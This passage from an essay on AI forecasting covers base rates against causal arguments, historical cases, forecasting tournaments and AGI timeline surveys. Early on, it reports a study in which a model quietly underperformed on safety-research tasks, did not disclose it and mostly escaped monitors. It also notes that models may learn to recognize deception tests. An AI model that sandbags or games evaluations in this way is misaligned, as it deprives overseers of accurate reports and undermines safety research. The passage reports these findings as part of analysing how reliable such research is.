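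Nobody knows how to write a similar statement for "this system will never deceive its operators". It would need a formal definition of deception that covers every situation the system might meet. Even Erdős's problems, which were about things like whole numbers and points on a plane, were sometimes ambiguous, and Bloom had to work out what Erdős had meant. Engineers can prove some narrower claims, such as that a program for isolating an AI system follows its specification, and AI should make that work much faster. For most alignment claims, though, the best available evidence is a test score. A model's deception score may fall because the model has become more honest or because it has learned to recognize the test.

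The AI doing the research may also be unreliable. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks described as safety research, and about 16% in matching tasks described as capabilities research. The model didn't disclose that it was underperforming, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. In mathematics, poor work wastes computing time, but Lean will reject a faulty proof. In alignment research, people could accept a false result and rely on it.

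Checking can also slow mathematics when nobody has written the proof in Lean. Bloom complains of AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or ever will. Most alignment research has to rely on this slower kind of checking. As in Davidson's example of the ten-hour job, the part that AI can't speed up limits the overall gain. If checking takes half the time spent on an alignment result, producing the result instantly would only double the overall pace.

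## Cases and scored forecasts in which causal reasoning met base rates

The old rate of solving mathematical problems became a poor guide once machines could work on them, and a forecaster who asked what produced that rate might have foreseen the change. But people always have reasons for setting a base rate aside, as the promoters of Edinburgh's tram presumably did, and those reasons are often wrong. It is hard to tell in advance when a causal argument deserves more trust than the record.

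### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in November 2008. One of their examples was Moore's law, the trend of computing power doubling about every 18 months. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extended the trend well past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky thought that made no sense, because human engineers, thinking at human speed, had produced the trend. If minds running a million times faster took over the engineering, progress ought to speed up, however long the old trend had held.

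He couldn't say by how much, so he called this a "weak inside view", a causal argument that gives the direction of a change but not its date or growth rate. He would trust such an argument over an extrapolation if it addressed the causes behind the trend and the evidence was lopsided enough. He accepted extending Moore's law from 2008 to 2015 because nothing was about to replace the engineers.

Hanson asked whether the theory fitted past growth curves, a check that had never occurred to Yudkowsky. He also objected that new abstractions are far too easy to invent. He thought people should test them on nearby cases, where there is plenty of data, before applying them to a distant future.

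One reader objected that engineers already relied on computers to design chips, and that each generation of chips needed more of this help just to keep the doubling time the same. This is a good objection because it means the supposed cause of a speed-up had been growing for years without causing one. Another reader complained that a prediction with no date can never fail. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't make up a date he didn't have.

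Taken together, these arguments suggest three conditions for letting causal reasoning override a base rate:

- Someone has already seen the mechanism work, at least on a small scale.
- Someone has measured a change in the process that produced the past cases.
- The argument makes predictions that could fail, and soon enough to be useful.

### Szilard and COVID-19

On September 11, 1933, Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from splitting atoms was talking moonshine. Past results supported him, because every experiment so far had used much more energy than it released. Szilard read about the speech the next day and thought of a way around the problem using the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered a year earlier. If an atom struck by one neutron gave off two, the reaction would keep growing on its own.

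Szilard was right, but in 1933 he didn't know of any element that behaved like this, and the ones he first suspected did not. He had nearly given up by the end of 1938, when chemists in Berlin split uranium. In March 1939 he and Walter Zinn found that splitting a uranium atom released about two neutrons, which was the first time anyone had seen the crucial step happen. Szilard recalled that Enrico Fermi had recently put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Fermi's team produced one in Chicago in December 1942.

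The early warnings about COVID-19 had better evidence from the start. On January 31, 2020, three researchers in Hong Kong estimated that about 76,000 people in Wuhan had caught the virus by January 25, when China had confirmed only about 2,000 cases. They put the doubling time at 6.4 days, which would multiply infections by 26 in a month, and warned that outbreaks in major cities around the world could become inevitable. The obvious comparisons at the time pointed to a much smaller outbreak. SARS killed 774 people in 2003 and then stopped, and MERS had killed fewer than 900 in more than seven years. The World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic on March 11.

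Doctors had seen the virus pass between people, and the growth rate was a measurement that another two weeks of data could have proved wrong. The warnings looked alarmist against the base rate from SARS and MERS, but less so against the base rate from new flu viruses, which had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009.

### Fusion, famine and the new economy

In August 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Physicists already knew that fusion powers the sun, and the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. But nobody had kept a hot enough gas in place for long enough to get useful energy from it, which proved much harder than physicists expected. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a target by hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though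 the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Fusion researchers often blame the delay on a lack of funding, and an American plan of 1976 did tie its dates to budgets that Congress never provided.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The population was growing by about 2% a year, faster than ever before, and India had just had two terrible harvests. The famines of the 1970s, including those in Ethiopia and Bangladesh, killed far fewer people than he predicted. India had imported 18,000 tons of high-yield wheat seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Ehrlich was right about the population trend but paid too little attention to the change in food production.

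In the late 1990s, many investors believed that the internet had created a new economy in which the old ways of valuing companies no longer applied. They often cited the claim, repeated by the US Commerce Department in 1998, that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew nearly 13-fold a year. AT&T researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko worked out that traffic was only doubling about once a year, although it had briefly grown much faster around 1995. The internet did change the economy, but that didn't justify the share prices, and the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

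| Argument | Had anyone seen the mechanism work? | Had anyone measured a change? | Could it soon fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction, 1933 | No | No | No |
| Chain reaction, March 1939 | Yes, the key step | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fusion power, 1955 | Only in stars and bombs | No | Not for 20 years |
| Famine, 1968 | Yes | Yes, in population | Yes |
| New economy, late 1990s | Partly | Yes, but the popular figure was wrong | Sometimes |

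The famine forecast arguably meets all three conditions and was still wrong, so they are not sufficient. A forecaster also has to look for changes that would counteract the predicted trend. Szilard's 1933 idea was correct but met none of the conditions, so they are not necessary either. They are also easier to apply in hindsight, because we now know which measurements to look for.

### Why the cases give no success rate

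Causal reasoning was more accurate than the base rate in two of these five cases, but 40% is not a reliable estimate of its success rate because it depends on who picked the cases. Replacing fusion and the dot-com boom with the ozone warning and the Moon landing would raise it to 80%. A reliable estimate would require, as with past warnings, a list that people compiled before they knew the outcomes. It would also require deciding which base rate to compare each argument with, and the COVID-19 case shows how much the result depends on that choice.

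Collections of AI predictions have the same problem. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so a list of them will make AI look overhyped. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades a forecast of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge, for a year in which the best score was 37.2%. It is fairer to ask many people the same questions in advance and score all the answers.

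### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change answered up to 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. Some questions were about the next few years and some were about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers.

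Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they had given to what actually happened on three standard tests and the Olympiad.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
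| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four outcomes all followed from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, and one surprise favors the experts by something like 2 or 4 to 1. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, which would favor the experts by about 65 to 1.

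On climate technology, the errors went the other way, with both groups expecting too much progress. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen and less accurate on AI. A habit of expecting little change may explain both results better than a misunderstanding specific to AI.

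Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

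### Accuracy now and risk in 2100

The organizers had hoped that short-run scores would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Steinhardt's curve for past disasters implies about a 14% chance of a catastrophe that large over the same period, and a steeper curve with an exponent of 1.4 implies 6%, so the history of disasters doesn't clearly support either group's forecasts.

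The short-run scores didn't favor either side, since the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. One reason may be that people who disagreed about extinction mostly agreed about the next few years. The organizers found surprisingly high agreement on 45 short-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI. Where the two groups made the same forecasts for 2025, the results couldn't show which group was right about 2100.

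The experts also weren't a random sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. Wording can affect the estimates too. When the organizers asked members of the public for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested how strongly this affects experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities.

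### Forecasts for 2025

People who expected faster progress answered similar questions in later surveys. Epoch AI helped analyze one in which 421 people made forecasts about AI for the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
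| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is expert level) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
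| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on the tests, but part of their accuracy on FrontierMath came from some of them seeing a big jump in the score before they answered. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement, and that later answers raised the median.

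Even a group this optimistic about AI forecast too little revenue. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, since revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from the correct starting figure would have given about $22 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey of 352 AI researchers six years later and judged their forecasts of 32 milestones "just right" overall. In an earlier Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy analyzed, forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

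### The LEAP panel and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its first results, in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026 top forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, but AI did so in September.

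In late 2025, the median expert on the panel expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%. But Todd, who was on the panel, gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, so the forecast was too low even allowing for luck.

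Todd's October 2026 review compares the panel's forecasts, including his own, with the results so far. He had expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, more than most panelists did. The score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high.

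Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The same caution may explain the low forecasts for both AI's economic effects and its test scores, though it led to accurate forecasts only for the economy. This success is also weak evidence about later years, because nearly every theory of how AI will affect growth predicts little effect this early.

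Todd found that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If you had assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months, you would have done well. This is consistent with the poor record of well-publicized predictions, because something that happens a year late still counts as a miss. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about most deadlines and still judge the pace better than people who expected no such advances for decades.

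### AGI forecasts of 2026

Expert panels and the AI Futures Project now disagree by more than 20 years about when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey of the LEAP panel in April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The question was whether most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

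The median expert put the chance of AGI this century at 80% and, if it happens, expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median of 2047. The headline date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' answers imply roughly even odds by the late 2050s.

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its forecasts have since moved later and then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less in the early stages. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) then moved the date earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for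 an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) were only slightly earlier and had very wide ranges. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

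| Forecaster and date | What arrives | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May | AGI, as LEAP defines it | 80% by 2100; median 2050 if so |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May | The same | 80% by 2100; median 2047 if so |
| Kokotajlo, August | Automated coder | Median November 2027 (80% range: January 2027 to April 2030) |
| Halstead, August | Automated coder | Median January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |
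| Lifland, August | Automated coder | Median January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The milestone in the last row is at least as demanding as LEAP's, yet its forecast is decades earlier, so the definitions don't explain the gap. LEAP's question does add a delay, because most panelists have to agree that AGI has arrived. Timing also matters, because the panel answered before the mathematical results of the summer and fall.

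The main reason for the November change was an estimate by METR. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a multiplier by November.

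Their argument partly meets the three conditions. AI does speed up some research, METR has tried to measure the effect, and the forecast will look bad if 2027 passes without such a system. The measurement is the weak part, because it covers only one company and METR would not be surprised if the true figure for overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues also couldn't explain why their model had been so wrong. One of their main methods was to keep only the model's runs that matched the new estimate and see when those runs predicted the next milestones. That is reasonable if the model is sound and events took one of its unlikely paths, but if the model itself is faulty, those runs aren't a reliable guide either.

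### Three explanations of the misses

The failed forecasts went wrong for different reasons. Some forecasters may have used the wrong reference class, as did anyone who based a forecast about AI on the past rate of solving famous mathematical problems.

Forecasters may also have done worse than a simple extrapolation because they neglected a visible trend. That happened with Cybench, where people who explained their low forecasts tended to stress how hard the test was instead of extrapolating past scores. Todd thinks he made a similar mistake by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points. On a steady exponential curve, that rise is a doubling, equivalent to one from 10% to 20%. Four doublings take a score from 2% to 32%, while adding two points four times takes it only to 10%.

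The clearest example comes from METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the LEAP survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Kokotajlo and colleagues had just estimated the current doubling time at four to four and a half months, and doubling every four months would bring it above six hours by the end of the year. A new model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. The experts also gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, although doubling every seven months would get there in the fall of 2027. Progress would have to slow sharply from the pace they forecast for 2026, and they may have expected this because longer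 tasks could be harder in ways the trend doesn't capture.

Forecasting errors are hardest to avoid when the pace really changes, because extending the old trend fails too. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a value halfway between the two trends, which was sensible but turned out to be too low. The difference compounds quickly. A time horizon that doubles every five and a half months grows 4.5-fold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. The change of pace was also part of the reason the AI revenue forecasts and the AI Futures Project's model failed.

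Some experts told Alexander that forecasting AI poses no special problem. They may be right, since most of the misses share one cause, and even forecasters who are right on average will sometimes be wrong about many related things at once. But the misses have continued for several years, and AI systems that now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions have also underestimated AI progress.

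Moving every AI forecast forward to correct for this would have improved the forecasts for FrontierMath and revenue, but it would have increased the errors in forecasts of software repairs and public concern in 2025, and of the economy in 2026.
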